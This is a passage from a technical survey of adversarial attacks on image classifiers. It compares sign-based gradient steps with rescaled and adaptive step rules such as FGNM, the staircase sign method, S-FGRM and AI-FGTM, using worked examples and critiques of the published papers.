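Under an $L_2$ limit, the pixel values share one budget, so moving one further leaves less for the others. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

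$$\delta \cdot g \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \|g\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon \|g\|_2 .$$

The attacker reaches this maximum only with a step along the gradient, $\delta = \varepsilon g / \|g\|_2$. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) derives both steps from one rule, which is to choose the vector with the largest dot product with the gradient among those of unit length in the norm that limits the attack.

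For example, if three pixel values have gradients of 0.5, −0.1 and 0.02, a sign step under the $L_\infty$ limit gains $0.62\varepsilon$. A step along the gradient can move the first pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$, so it moves the other two by only $0.2\varepsilon$ and $0.04\varepsilon$ and gains $0.52\varepsilon$.

### The angle between the gradient and its signs

A sign step usually points well away from the gradient. If $N$ is the number of pixel values and none of the gradients is zero, the cosine between them is

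$$\cos\theta = \frac{g \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g)}{\|g\|_2 \, \|\mathrm{sign}(g)\|_2} = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{N}\,\|g\|_2} .$$

This is the average magnitude of the entries divided by their root mean square, so it measures how evenly the gradient is spread over the pixels. It equals 1 if all entries have the same magnitude, and it approaches $1/\sqrt{N}$ if a single entry dominates. For normally distributed entries it is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. For entries with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and more extreme values, it is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

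*Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) measured the cosine between the gradient and its sign on 1,000 ImageNet-style images, using the combined gradient of three networks at the first step of an attack. The average was 0.64, an angle of about 50 degrees, which implies that the standard deviation of the magnitudes is about 1.2 times their mean. The magnitudes of real gradients are therefore even more uneven than those of a Laplace distribution. This is hard to reconcile with *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019), which assumed that the magnitudes do not differ much and reported that its own measurements agreed.

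### Does the angle waste part of the step?

Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, argue that it does. They add up the first-order gains of all $T$ steps of an attack:

$$J(x^{adv}_T) \approx J(x) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \|\delta_t\|_2 \, \|g_t\|_2 \cos\theta_t ,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the step taken at time $t$ and $\theta_t$ is its angle to the gradient $g_t$. A sign step of size $\alpha$ has an $L_2$ length of $\alpha\sqrt{N}$ and a cosine below 1. A step of the same length along the gradient has a cosine of exactly 1. If the sign step's cosine is 0.64, the step along the gradient gains 1.56 times as much. Cheng and colleagues therefore replace the sign step with a step along the gradient.

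This comparison keeps the $L_2$ length fixed, although the attack has an $L_\infty$ limit. A step along the gradient has to move some pixel values by more than $\alpha$ to be as long as a sign step. Those values reach the limit early and are then clipped. Cheng and colleagues recognise that clipping shortens the step and turns it away from the gradient, and that it is then complicated to say which step is better. They argue "in a qualitative way" that a clipped step should still be closer to the gradient than a sign step, and gain more in total, because it keeps some of the gradient's proportions.

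We can test this on their own example, which has two pixel values with gradients of 0.5 and 0.1. The angle between the gradient and its signs is 33.7 degrees. Suppose that the gradient stays the same for ten steps, that $\alpha = \varepsilon/10$ and that clipping keeps both pixel values within $\varepsilon$. The total gains, in units of $\varepsilon$, are then:

| Steps taken | Sign steps | Equally long steps along the gradient |
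|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 9 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Each step along the gradient moves the first pixel value by $0.139\varepsilon$ and the second by $0.028\varepsilon$. The attack is ahead until the eighth step, when the first pixel value reaches the limit. After that, only the second can still move, and its movement adds less than $0.003\varepsilon$ per step. The second pixel value would need 37 steps to reach the limit.

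Cheng and colleagues are right that the clipped perturbation is closer to the gradient, at an angle of about 4 degrees compared with 33.7 degrees for the sign steps. It still gains less because it is shorter, with an $L_2$ length of $1.04\varepsilon$ instead of $1.41\varepsilon$, and the difference in length outweighs the difference in angle.

The result also holds for gradients with more than two pixel values. In the same calculation for a constant gradient with many normally distributed entries, steps along the gradient have a larger total gain than sign steps at first, but a smaller one from the eighth step on. After ten steps, they have gained 14% less, or 17% less if the entries follow a Laplace distribution. These figures show that the angle alone is no reason to abandon the sign, but they don't predict which rule transfers better, because the gradient in a real attack changes after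 every step.

### When should a pixel move only part of the way?

Not knowing the victim's gradient $g'$ doesn't justify taking smaller steps at pixels where the surrogate's gradient is close to zero, even though the surrogate's sign is a poor guide to the victim's there. A short geometric argument, which doesn't rely on any of these papers, shows why.

Let $\bar g'$ be the average of all the gradients that the victim might have, given what the attacker knows. A perturbation $\delta$ then raises the victim's loss by $\delta \cdot \bar g'$ on average. The perturbations within an $L_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ form an $N$-dimensional cube, and a linear function on a cube always reaches its maximum at a corner. That corner is $\varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\bar g')$, so every pixel value should move by the full $\varepsilon$.

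Suppose the victim's gradient at one pixel is +0.1 with probability 51% and −0.1 with probability 49%, so its average is 0.002. Moving the pixel up by $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by $0.002\varepsilon$ on average, and moving it half as far raises the loss half as much. Uncertainty about the sign therefore lowers the expected gain, but the best move is still the full step up by $\varepsilon$.

Something else has to make a partial move worthwhile, such as curvature or a cost on the $L_2$ length. If the loss curves downwards with strength $h$ along every pixel value, the average gain becomes

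$$\delta \cdot \bar g' - \frac{h}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2 ,$$

and the best move for each pixel value is $\bar g'_i / h$, cut off at $\pm\varepsilon$. With little curvature, almost every pixel value reaches the cut-off and the best step is a sign step. With strong curvature, most pixel values should move in proportion to their gradients, which is a rescaled step. For gradients of 0.5 and 0.1 and $h = 0.2/\varepsilon$, the first pixel value should move by $\varepsilon$ and the second by $\varepsilon/2$. The formula is the same if $h$ is a price that the attacker puts on $L_2$ length, for instance to make the perturbation less visible.

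Noise in the gradients is another reason to keep the magnitudes in an attack with many steps. Suppose a pixel's gradient is −0.1 at four steps and +1 at the fifth. Sign steps move the pixel down by a net three steps, while rescaled steps move it up. If random noise caused the differences, the sum of the five gradients is usually a better guide to the true direction than a count of their signs, so the pixel should go up. Once the attacker knows the direction, the cube argument applies again, and the pixel should move by the full $\varepsilon$. MI-FGSM comes close to this because it adds up the gradients with their magnitudes and only then takes the sign.

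The cube argument concerns the average rise in loss. An attacker only needs the victim's loss to pass a threshold, and once the average rise is comfortably more than enough, the attacker may accept a slightly lower average to make the result less variable. Changing pixels where the gradient's sign is uncertain adds more variation than gain. If the uncertainties at different pixels are independent, avoiding this variation has much the same effect as penalizing the step's $L_2$ length.

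### Practical advantages of the sign

Raw gradients are far too small to add to an image. Zhang and colleagues give about $10^{-9}$ for the smallest entries, while an image with 8 bits per value can't store a change smaller than 1/255, or about 0.004. An attack step therefore has to enlarge the gradient, by a factor that varies from image to image. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to $1 - p(y|x)$ as the network becomes more confident. If a network gives the true label a probability of 99.99% instead of 90%, the gradient is about a thousand times smaller, other things being equal. The signs don't depend on this scale, so the same step size works for every image and every surrogate. Dividing the gradient by its length has the same advantage, so this is more an argument against raw gradients than against rescaled steps.

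Sign steps also use the whole $L_\infty$ budget. If a pixel's gradient keeps its sign for all $T$ steps of size $\varepsilon/T$, the pixel value ends exactly $\varepsilon$ from where it started, however small the gradient is. Larger steps get it there sooner. Zhang and colleagues, who want to replace the sign, mention this speed as one reason attackers adopted it.

The sign step loses its advantage under an $L_2$ limit, as Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly explain using MNIST. On an image of 28 × 28 pixels, an $L_2$ limit of 3 lets a sign step move each pixel by only about 0.1, a third of the 0.3 that their $L_\infty$ limit allows. Under the same $L_2$ limit, an attack that isn't restricted to signs could move ten well-chosen pixels by 0.9 each.

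### How many signs have to be right?

Ilyas and colleagues tested how accurate an attacker's gradient has to be by giving a one-step attack the correct signs for some pixel values and random signs for the rest. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. With correct signs for a random 20% of the pixel values, it fooled the network on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images. About half of the random signs were also correct by chance, so roughly 60% of all the signs were correct.

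Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly repeated the test on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using correct signs for the pixel values with the largest gradients. When 30% of the signs were correct, each of the three networks misclassified about 70% of the images. They counted only images that the network had originally classified correctly, which on ImageNet were 792 out of 1,000. The figure of more than 60% may include images that the network would have misclassified anyway. Using $L_2$ limits instead made the attack much weaker on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

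The first-order estimate helps explain why so few correct signs are enough. Random signs contribute nothing on average, so a step with correct signs for a random 20% of the pixel values and random signs for the rest keeps 20% of the full gain. If the correct signs are instead for the 30% of pixel values with the largest gradient magnitudes, the step keeps about 58% of the gain when the gradients are normally distributed and 66% when they have a Laplace distribution.

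These were white-box tests with part of the information removed, and a transfer attack has much less information. If the full sign step has a cosine of 0.64 with the gradient, a step with 20% of its signs correct and the rest random has a cosine of about 0.13. That is more than five times the average cosine of 0.024 between the gradients of surrogates and unseen models under MI-FGSM. The tests suggest that the signs of small gradients matter little for fooling the network that produced them. They don't prove that magnitudes are useless, since the experimenters needed magnitudes to find the largest 30%.

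Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly used this tolerance for errors to build an attack that queries the victim's loss and estimates only the signs. It starts with arbitrary signs, reverses all of them, and keeps the change if the loss rises. Then it does the same with the signs for each half of the pixel values, each quarter, and so on down to single values. If the loss is close enough to linear, the attack can match FGSM with the victim's true gradient after about $2N$ queries.

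In practice, the attack needed far fewer queries. On an ordinary MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, it succeeded on every image after an average of 12 queries. On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.0625, it raised the error rate of an adversarially trained Inception-v3 from 26.7% to 40.6% after 20 queries and to 90.8% after 1,000. The best transfer attack in an earlier study of the same network raised the error rate from 24.2% to 33.4%. In its first 20 queries, the attack flips the signs of at least a sixteenth of the image at a time, so even a very coarse pattern of signs can fool a network. *Sign Bits Are All You Need for Black-Box Attacks*, the version published in 2020, adds that an attack based on signs needs less memory and no tuning.

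### Oscillation at a constant step size

A sign step stays the same length however small the gradient becomes, so an attack with a constant step size $\alpha$ can't settle on a maximum. Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel's value is $0.3\alpha$ above its current value. The next sign step moves it up by $\alpha$, which is too far, and the step after that moves it back to where it started. A step proportional to the gradient gets shorter near the maximum. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly saw the same problem when they used their sign method to minimise the distance to a random point with a fixed step size of 0.01. It made fast progress at first, then stopped improving and began to oscillate.

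It is less clear how much of an attack on an image is oscillation. Zhu and colleagues adjust the size of each step to counter fluctuation, but Ilyas and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.9 between successive gradients along an attack's path. If the gradients' entries are normally distributed, only about 14% of the signs would change per step. However, the attack they followed estimates the gradient from queries, so it moves partly in random directions, and the gradient may change less along those than along its own direction.

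More steps make transfer worse for I-FGSM. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example*, ran it with one to five steps on a ResNet-18 and found that attacks with four or more steps transferred less well than a single FGSM step. They suspected that gradients close to the original image transfer better, so they tried four schedules that start with large steps and shrink them logarithmically, linearly, quadratically or exponentially, with the steps always adding up to the budget. These schedules raised the average success rate on other networks by 2.7 to 3.0 percentage points compared with constant steps, but it stayed below that of FGSM.

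The exponential schedule uses about 63% of the budget in its first step. The remaining steps can't reverse that step, so nearly every pixel value ends up on the same side of its original value as under FGSM. The only difference is that some values move less far. The attack still transferred less well than FGSM, so the later steps must have hurt transfer by pulling pixel values back from the limit, which is consistent with the cube argument.

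Zhang and colleagues then chose the opposite schedule, with steps that grow. One copy of the image takes small early steps and collects gradients near the original. A second copy, which becomes the adversarial example, moves according to the sign of the average of all gradients collected so far, so the large steps come when the average contains the most information.

### Decaying steps

Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, blame the constant step size for the loss of transfer. They built adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 and tested them on an Inception-v3. The success rate of I-FGSM peaked at 37.1% after two steps and fell to 15.5% after 20. To explain this, they rewrite the sign step for one pixel value as an ordinary gradient step:

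$$\alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_i) = \frac{\alpha}{|g_i|} \cdot g_i .$$

Seen this way, the step size is $\alpha/|g_i|$, which grows as the gradient shrinks. Proofs that gradient methods converge usually require the step size to decay. Tao and colleagues therefore never let it grow. In their version of MI-FGSM, each pixel value has a multiplier $d$ that starts at 1 and can only fall:

$$d_{t,i} = \min\Big(\frac{1}{|g_{t+1,i}|},\; d_{t-1,i}\Big), \qquad x^{adv}_{t+1,i} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x^{adv}_{t,i} + \alpha_t \, d_{t,i} \, g_{t+1,i}\big\} .$$

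Here $g_{t+1,i}$ is the momentum at pixel value $i$. If its magnitude reaches a new maximum of at least 1, the pixel value takes a full step of $\alpha_t$. If the magnitude later falls to half of that maximum, the pixel value takes half a full step. Pixel values whose momentum has never reached 1 in magnitude move in proportion to it. The method therefore rescales steps as well as making them decay.

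How much it rescales depends on the scale of the momentum. The printed algorithm divides each gradient by its $L_1$ norm, which makes the momentum as small as in the printed formula for NI-FGSM. The multiplier would then stay at 1 for almost every pixel value, and the whole attack would use less than a thousandth of the budget on average. Dividing by the mean magnitude instead gives a momentum of around 1, so the published results presumably come from that version.

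Tao and colleagues prove that their method converges. If the loss $J$ is concave within the budget, the overall step size decays as $\alpha_t = \gamma/\sqrt{t}$ and the momentum's decay factor shrinks geometrically, then

$$J(x^*) - J(\bar x^{adv}_T) \le O\big(1/\sqrt{T}\big) ,$$

where $x^*$ is the image with the highest loss within the budget and $\bar x^{adv}_T$ is the average of the images from all $T$ steps. The last line of the printed proof contains a term that doesn't shrink with $T$, but this looks like a slip, because dividing the line before it by $T$ removes the problem.

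The theorem has little bearing on the attack that Tao and colleagues tested. In their experiments, the overall step size is a constant $\varepsilon\gamma/T$, and the adversarial example is the last image instead of the average. The bound also grows with the number of pixel values, so after ten steps on a real image it is far too large to be informative. They justify assuming a concave loss by noting that a successful adversarial example has a higher loss than the original, but that would also be true if the loss rose in a straight line or ever more steeply. Above all, the theorem concerns the surrogate's loss, and MI-FGSM already fools each surrogate in their tests on at least 99.8% of images.

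Their experiments are more persuasive. They added the decaying steps to MI-FGSM, to MEF and to OPS, a recent attack that averages gradients over many randomly transformed and perturbed copies of the image. The table shows success rates for a budget of 16/255 and ten steps, calculated from Tao and colleagues' figures and averaged over the six ordinarily trained networks other than the surrogate. Each cell lists the rate without decaying steps first, then the rate with them.

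| Attack | Built on ResNet-50 (%) | Built on VGG-16 (%) | Built on ViT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 35.2 → 39.4 | 47.5 → 49.0 | 52.1 → 56.7 |
| MEF | 85.9 → 85.6 | 68.9 → 71.2 | 82.2 → 83.3 |
| OPS | 95.6 → 96.5 | 88.8 → 90.0 | 94.2 → 96.4 |

Eight of the nine averages rose, but mostly by small amounts. With MEF on ResNet-50, the success rate on ViT fell from 65.3% to 58.7%. Tao and colleagues expect only moderate gains where an attack's momentum is already stable, as in OPS. The modified MI-FGSM's success rate also stayed steadier than the original's as the number of steps grew. It rose by between 0.3 and 3.7 percentage points against most defended networks, but fell by 1.2 points against the image-cleaning defence HGD.

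These gains may not come from the decay. Tao and colleagues chose $\gamma$ between 2 and 4, so a full step is two to four times as long as the usual $\varepsilon/T$. When they varied $\gamma$ for the attack from ResNet-50 on Inception-v3, the success rate rose until $\gamma$ reached about 2 and then levelled off at around 47%. Their main results, however, give 41.3% for the same pair. If the original MI-FGSM used its usual step size, as seems likely from its success rates, the comparison changes step length, decay, and how far pixel values with little momentum move, all at once.

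## How do rescaling methods keep the magnitude of the gradient?

Decaying steps make some pixel values move less than others only as a side effect. Other attacks change the step rule itself so that pixel values with larger gradients move further. Three of them, the non-sign method, the staircase sign method and S-FGRM, do this by giving each pixel value in a sign step its own weight:

$$x^{adv}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x^{adv}_t + \alpha \, w \odot \mathrm{sign}(g)\big\} .$$

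Here $g$ is the input gradient (or the momentum, if the attack uses momentum), $w$ is the list of weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. In an ordinary sign step, every weight is 1.

Weights proportional to the gradient would keep all of its information, but the entries of a real gradient differ enormously in size. In *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that most entries are extremely small, and they give 0.8 and $10^{-8}$ as an example of the difference. With proportional weights, most of the change to the image would therefore fall on a small share of the pixel values. The rescaling methods differ mainly in how much of this difference in size they keep. All of them respect the $L_\infty$ budget, under which a sign step increases the loss the most if the loss is linear.

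### Weights proportional to the gradient

The fast gradient non-sign method (FGNM) of Cheng and colleagues multiplies the whole gradient by a single number $\zeta$ and then clips the result. In the fixed-norm form,

$$\zeta = \frac{\|\mathrm{sign}(g)\|_2}{\|g\|_2} = \frac{\sqrt{N}}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad w_i = \zeta\,|g_i| .$$

Before clipping, the rescaled step has the same length as a sign step and points along the gradient. A pixel value moves by $\alpha$ if its gradient equals the root mean square of all the gradient entries.

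The K-th-value form sets $\zeta$ to the $K$-th largest $1/|g_i|$ across all pixel values. The pixel value with the $K$-th smallest gradient magnitude therefore moves by exactly $\alpha$, and those with larger gradient magnitudes move further. A larger $K$ makes $\zeta$ smaller, which shortens the steps and reduces clipping.

Cheng and colleagues tried $K$ at intervals of 500 on images with 268,203 pixel values, and chose 120,000 for ordinary victims and 200,000 for adversarially trained ones. The pixel value that moves by $\alpha$ is then at about the 45th and the 75th percentile of gradient size, respectively. With $K = 120{,}000$, the unclipped step is 1.7 times as long as in the fixed-norm form if the gradients are normally distributed, and 2.4 times as long if they follow a Laplace distribution. With $K = 200{,}000$, the steps are about the same length in both forms. Cheng and colleagues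 chose these values by comparing success rates on the victims, which an attacker without access to the victims could not do.

They also measured the length of the pixel changes and their cosine with the gradient. The table shows the results with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, with the lengths recalculated relative to the matching sign attack:

| Attack | Relative length | Cosine with the gradient |
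|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM (sign) | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Fixed-norm FGNM | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| K-th-value FGNM | 1.73 | 0.92 |
| MI-FGSM (sign with momentum) | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Fixed-norm FGNM with momentum | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| K-th-value FGNM with momentum | 1.07 | 0.60 |

(Cheng and colleagues label these results $K = 12{,}000$, but that would produce far longer steps, so they probably meant 120,000.)

Without momentum, both forms follow the gradient much more closely than sign steps do. Clipping has little effect, because only 0.8% of the pixel values would have exceeded the limit at the tenth step of the fixed-norm attack. A calculation with a constant gradient predicts much more clipping because it doesn't account for how often successive moves cancel out. The comparison between steps of equal length is therefore fairer to FGNM here than it first appeared.

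With momentum, successive moves add up, and the share that would have gone past the limit rises to 15%. The K-th-value form then has a slightly lower cosine than the sign attack on all four surrogates that Cheng and colleagues measured. If this form transfers better than MI-FGSM, a better match with the surrogate's gradient can't be the reason.

### Weights based on rank

The staircase sign method of Zhang and colleagues uses only the order of the magnitudes. At each step, the attacker:

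1. computes the gradient,
2. sorts the magnitudes and divides the pixel values into $K$ groups of equal size, from the smallest gradients to the largest,
3. gives every pixel value in group $k$ the weight $w = (2k+1)/K$, where $k$ runs from 0 to $K-1$,
4. multiplies the weights by the signs and by $\alpha$, moves the image and clips it.

In this method, $K$ is the number of groups, and with $K = 1$ the rule is the sign step. Zhang and colleagues use $K = 64$, so the weights run from 0.016 to 1.98. Their mean is exactly 1, so the total movement before clipping is the same as for a sign step. The $L_2$ length of the unclipped step is about 15% greater because the same movement is spread less evenly.

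Zhang and colleagues prove that a pixel value moves by the whole budget on average. Their proof treats the weights at different steps as independent, which assumes that a pixel with a small gradient at one step is no more likely than any other to have a small one at the next. If the ranks and signs never changed, the half of the pixel values with weights below 1 would not reach the limit. Clipping would stop the other half at the limit, so the average change would be 75% of the budget. In a real attack, the average is probably between 75% and 100%.

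Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.84 between the staircase step and the gradient, compared with 0.64 for the sign. They didn't aim for a cosine of 1 because the victim's gradient only resembles the surrogate's, and they argue that following the surrogate too closely would overfit to it. That argument supports departing somewhat from the surrogate's gradient, but it doesn't explain why the step should use ranks. When the magnitudes are nearly equal, a staircase step follows the gradient less closely than a sign step does. For gradients of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the sign step has a cosine of 0.98 with the gradient, while a staircase step with five groups has a cosine of 0.95. Real gradients are uneven enough that the staircase step has the higher cosine on average.

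### Weights based on logarithms

The sampling-based fast gradient rescaling method (S-FGRM) of Han and colleagues replaces the sign function with

$$\mathrm{rescale}(g) = c \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g) \odot \sigma\big(\mathrm{norm}(\log_2 |g|)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

The logarithm spreads out magnitudes that lie close to zero, so 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 become −1, −2 and −3. The function norm subtracts the mean of these logarithms over the image and divides by their standard deviation. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ then maps the result to the range from 0 to 1, and the factor $c = 2$ widens this range to 0 to 2. Finally, the method restores the original signs.

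A little algebra shows more directly what the function does. Let $G$ be the geometric mean of the magnitudes and $s$ the standard deviation of their natural logarithms. The weight is then

$$w_i = \frac{c}{1 + \left(G/|g_i|\right)^{1/s}} .$$

With $c = 2$, a pixel value whose gradient equals $G$ has a weight of 1. Weights are close to 2 for much larger gradients and close to 0 for much smaller ones. Han and colleagues chose base 2 because it relates to how computers store numbers, but the base cancels out, so any other would give the same weights. The factor $c$ changes only the length of the unclipped step, not its direction. A larger $c$ makes clipping more common, and Han and colleagues suspect this is why larger values worked less reliably against adversarially trained victims.

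Dividing by the standard deviation removes the information about how unequal the gradients are. For example, with two pixel values whose gradients differ in magnitude, the standardised logarithms are always +1 and −1, so the weights are always 1.46 and 0.54. Han and colleagues give these weights for gradients of 0.8 and $10^{-8}$ as an example of how the function keeps relative magnitudes, but gradients of 0.80 and 0.79 would get the same weights.

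With more pixel values, the function preserves the relative position of each gradient magnitude on a logarithmic scale, but not the ratios between magnitudes. For example, squaring every magnitude squares every ratio but leaves the weights unchanged. S-FGRM still keeps more information about magnitude than the staircase, which keeps only the order.

The formula fails when a gradient is exactly zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Adding a tiny constant to every magnitude would prevent this.

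The first version of the paper (2022) uses a different function, $\ln(1 + \text{min-max}(-\log_2|g|))$, where min-max rescales the values to the range from 0 to 1. As printed, this function reverses the intended order, giving the largest gradient a weight of 0 and the smallest a weight of 0.69. It also leaves out the sign. The 2023 version with the sigmoid function corrects both problems.

### The same gradient under each rule

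Suppose an image has only five pixel values, with gradient magnitudes of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. The table lists the weights in that order and the cosine between the unclipped step and the gradient. It also lists the final change to each pixel value, in units of $\varepsilon$, after ten steps of $\alpha = \varepsilon/10$ with a constant gradient. The staircase has five groups, and the K-th-value form of FGNM uses $K = 3$, the middle value.

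| Step rule | Weights | Cosine | Change after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| FGNM, fixed norm | 1.94, 0.97, 0.48, 0.24, 0.12 | 1 | 1, 0.97, 0.48, 0.24, 0.12 |
| FGNM, K-th value | 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.25 |
| Staircase | 1.8, 1.4, 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.96 | 1, 1, 1, 0.6, 0.2 |
| S-FGRM | 1.61, 1.34, 1.00, 0.66, 0.39 | 0.93 | 1, 1, 1, 0.66, 0.39 |

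In the fixed-norm form, the first pixel value moves 16 times as far per step as the last. The ratio is 9 for the staircase and about 4 for S-FGRM.

After clipping, the K-th-value form, the staircase and S-FGRM produce very similar perturbations, although their individual steps looked quite different. All three move the pixel values with the three largest gradients to the limit, as sign steps do, and differ from sign steps only where the gradient is small. So if an attack's gradients are steady, the choice among them should matter less than one would expect from the cosines of single steps. It could matter more if the gradients keep changing, because then fewer pixel values reach the limit.

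If the last gradient were 1/1024 instead of 1/32, the staircase weights would stay the same because the order of the gradients would not change. The S-FGRM weights would become 1.44, 1.31, 1.16, 1.00 and 0.26. The very small gradient lowers the mean of the logarithms, which raises the weight of the pixel whose gradient is 1/16 from 0.66 to 1.00.

### Depth-first sampling

S-FGRM also uses neighbourhood sampling. In most sampling attacks, the attacker draws every neighbour around the current image. Han and colleagues draw each one around the previous neighbour instead, and they named this depth-first sampling after a search method that keeps following one branch before it tries another:

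$$x^{(0)} = x^{adv}_t, \qquad x^{(i+1)} = x^{(i)} + \xi_i, \qquad \hat g = \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{i=0}^{N} \nabla J(x^{(i)}, y) .$$

Here $N$ is the number of neighbours, not the number of pixel values. Each entry of the noise $\xi_i$ is a random number between $-\beta\varepsilon$ and $+\beta\varepsilon$. With $N = 12$ and $\beta = 1.5$, the attack averages 13 gradients at every step, one at the current image and 12 at its neighbours. Han and colleagues found that transfer improved quickly as $N$ grew and peaked at about 12.

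Rescaling is sensitive to small errors. Most gradients are so close to zero that a tiny numerical error can multiply their size, which changes the logarithm of that size a great deal but leaves the sign the same. Averaging over samples reduces such errors, which is why rescaling is combined with sampling.

The argument covers only errors that change a gradient's size. If an error reverses the sign of a tiny gradient, a sign step moves the pixel value by the full $\alpha$ in the wrong direction, whereas S-FGRM barely moves it. Rescaling is therefore more sensitive than taking the sign to some errors but less sensitive to others, and sampling could help a sign attack just as much.

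Depth-first sampling also draws neighbours much further from the image. The neighbours follow a random walk, so their typical distance grows with the square root of the number of draws. With a budget of 16/255, the twelfth neighbour typically differs from the current image by 48/255 per pixel value, compared with 14/255 for a neighbour in VMI-FGSM. Han and colleagues suggest that sampling in a chain explores the surrogate's decision boundaries and so reduces overfitting. A wider neighbourhood might have the same effect without a chain, which a researcher could test by drawing independent neighbours at the same distances.

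### The full S-FGRM attack

Han and colleagues combine both parts with MI-FGSM and call the result SMI-FGRM. Each of the ten steps works as follows:

1. Draw the chain of 12 neighbours and compute the gradient at all 13 points.
2. Average the 13 gradients.
3. Add the average to the momentum in the same way as MI-FGSM.
4. Apply the rescale function to the momentum.
5. Multiply the result by the usual step size $\alpha = \varepsilon/T$, add it to the image, and clip.

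The printed algorithm leaves out the clipping, but an implementation needs it because the weights can approach 2. Without clipping, ten steps could move a pixel value by almost twice the budget. For the NI-FGSM version, the attacker starts the chain at the look-ahead point.

The 2026 benchmark describes a slightly different attack. In the formula of Wang and colleagues, the rescale function comes before the averaging:

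$$g_t = \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{i=0}^{N} \mathrm{rescale}\big(\nabla J(x^{(i)}, y)\big) .$$

Rescaling before averaging, instead of after, can change which way a pixel moves. Suppose one pixel's gradient is +2 at one of the 13 points and −0.1 at each of the other 12. Its average is +0.06, so the original method moves the pixel up if the earlier momentum is negligible. If we rescale first, with $G = 0.5$ and $s = 1$ at every point, the gradient of +2 becomes +1.6 and each −0.1 becomes −0.33. The average is now −0.18, so the pixel moves down.

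Rescaling before accumulating limits how much a single point can contribute, much as taking the sign at each point would. The benchmark's formula doesn't show how the attack turns the accumulated result into a step. If the benchmark's code follows the formula, its S-FGRM results are for a different attack from the one Han and colleagues tested.

### Steps that adapt to each pixel's history

The methods so far compare a pixel's gradient with those of the other pixels. A second family compares it with the same pixel's gradients at earlier steps. The best-known member is AI-FGTM, by Zou, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable*, which borrows from the training algorithm Adam. It keeps two running totals, one of the gradients and one of their squares:

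$$m_{t+1} = m_t + \mu_1 g_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + \mu_2 g_t^2, \qquad x^{adv}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x^{adv}_t + \alpha_t \tanh\Big(\frac{\lambda\, m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1}} + \delta}\Big)\Big\} .$$

The step size $\alpha_t$ grows with each step, and the step sizes add up to $\varepsilon$. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, leaves small numbers almost unchanged and turns large ones into nearly +1 or −1. Zou and colleagues chose tanh over the sign function because the sign function enlarges small gradients, which makes the perturbation more visible than necessary.

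However, the division by $\sqrt{v_{t+1}}$ removes the magnitudes before tanh is applied. After the first step, $m$ is $\mu_1 g$ and $\sqrt{v}$ is $\sqrt{\mu_2}\,|g|$, so their ratio has the same size for every pixel value, except where the gradient is not much larger than the constant $\delta = 10^{-8}$. All five pixel values in the example would therefore move equally far.

The attack moves a pixel further when its gradient is consistent from step to step. Suppose $\lambda$, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are all 1. A pixel whose gradient is the same at three steps has a ratio of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ and moves by 94% of the step size. A pixel with gradients of 3, −1 and −1 has a ratio of 0.30 and moves by 29%, whereas MI-FGSM would move it by a full step.

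AI-FGTM makes the perturbation smaller. Zou and colleagues measured an average change of 10.46 per pixel value for an attack based on MI-FGSM that used the sign function and a budget of 16. Replacing the sign function with tanh reduced the average to 9.14, and adding the Adam-style totals reduced it to 7.86.

*Adapting Step-size* (2023) removes the sign in a similar way. Its attacks, AdaI-FGM and AdaMI-FGM, set each pixel value's step size from its accumulated gradients. This puts the gradients on a similar scale, so the sign function is unnecessary. AdaMSI-FGM combines an adaptive step size with an adaptive momentum parameter, and Wang and colleagues say it aims to overcome the sign step's failure to converge. AdaMI, from *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, calculates the scale from the momentum instead of the individual gradients. The paper proves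 that AdaMI converges for convex problems, and suggests that it may be the first momentum attack with such a guarantee. Tao and colleagues took their never-growing step sizes from AMSGrad, a version of Adam whose modified step sizes restored a proof of convergence.

### Raw gradients without repeated clipping

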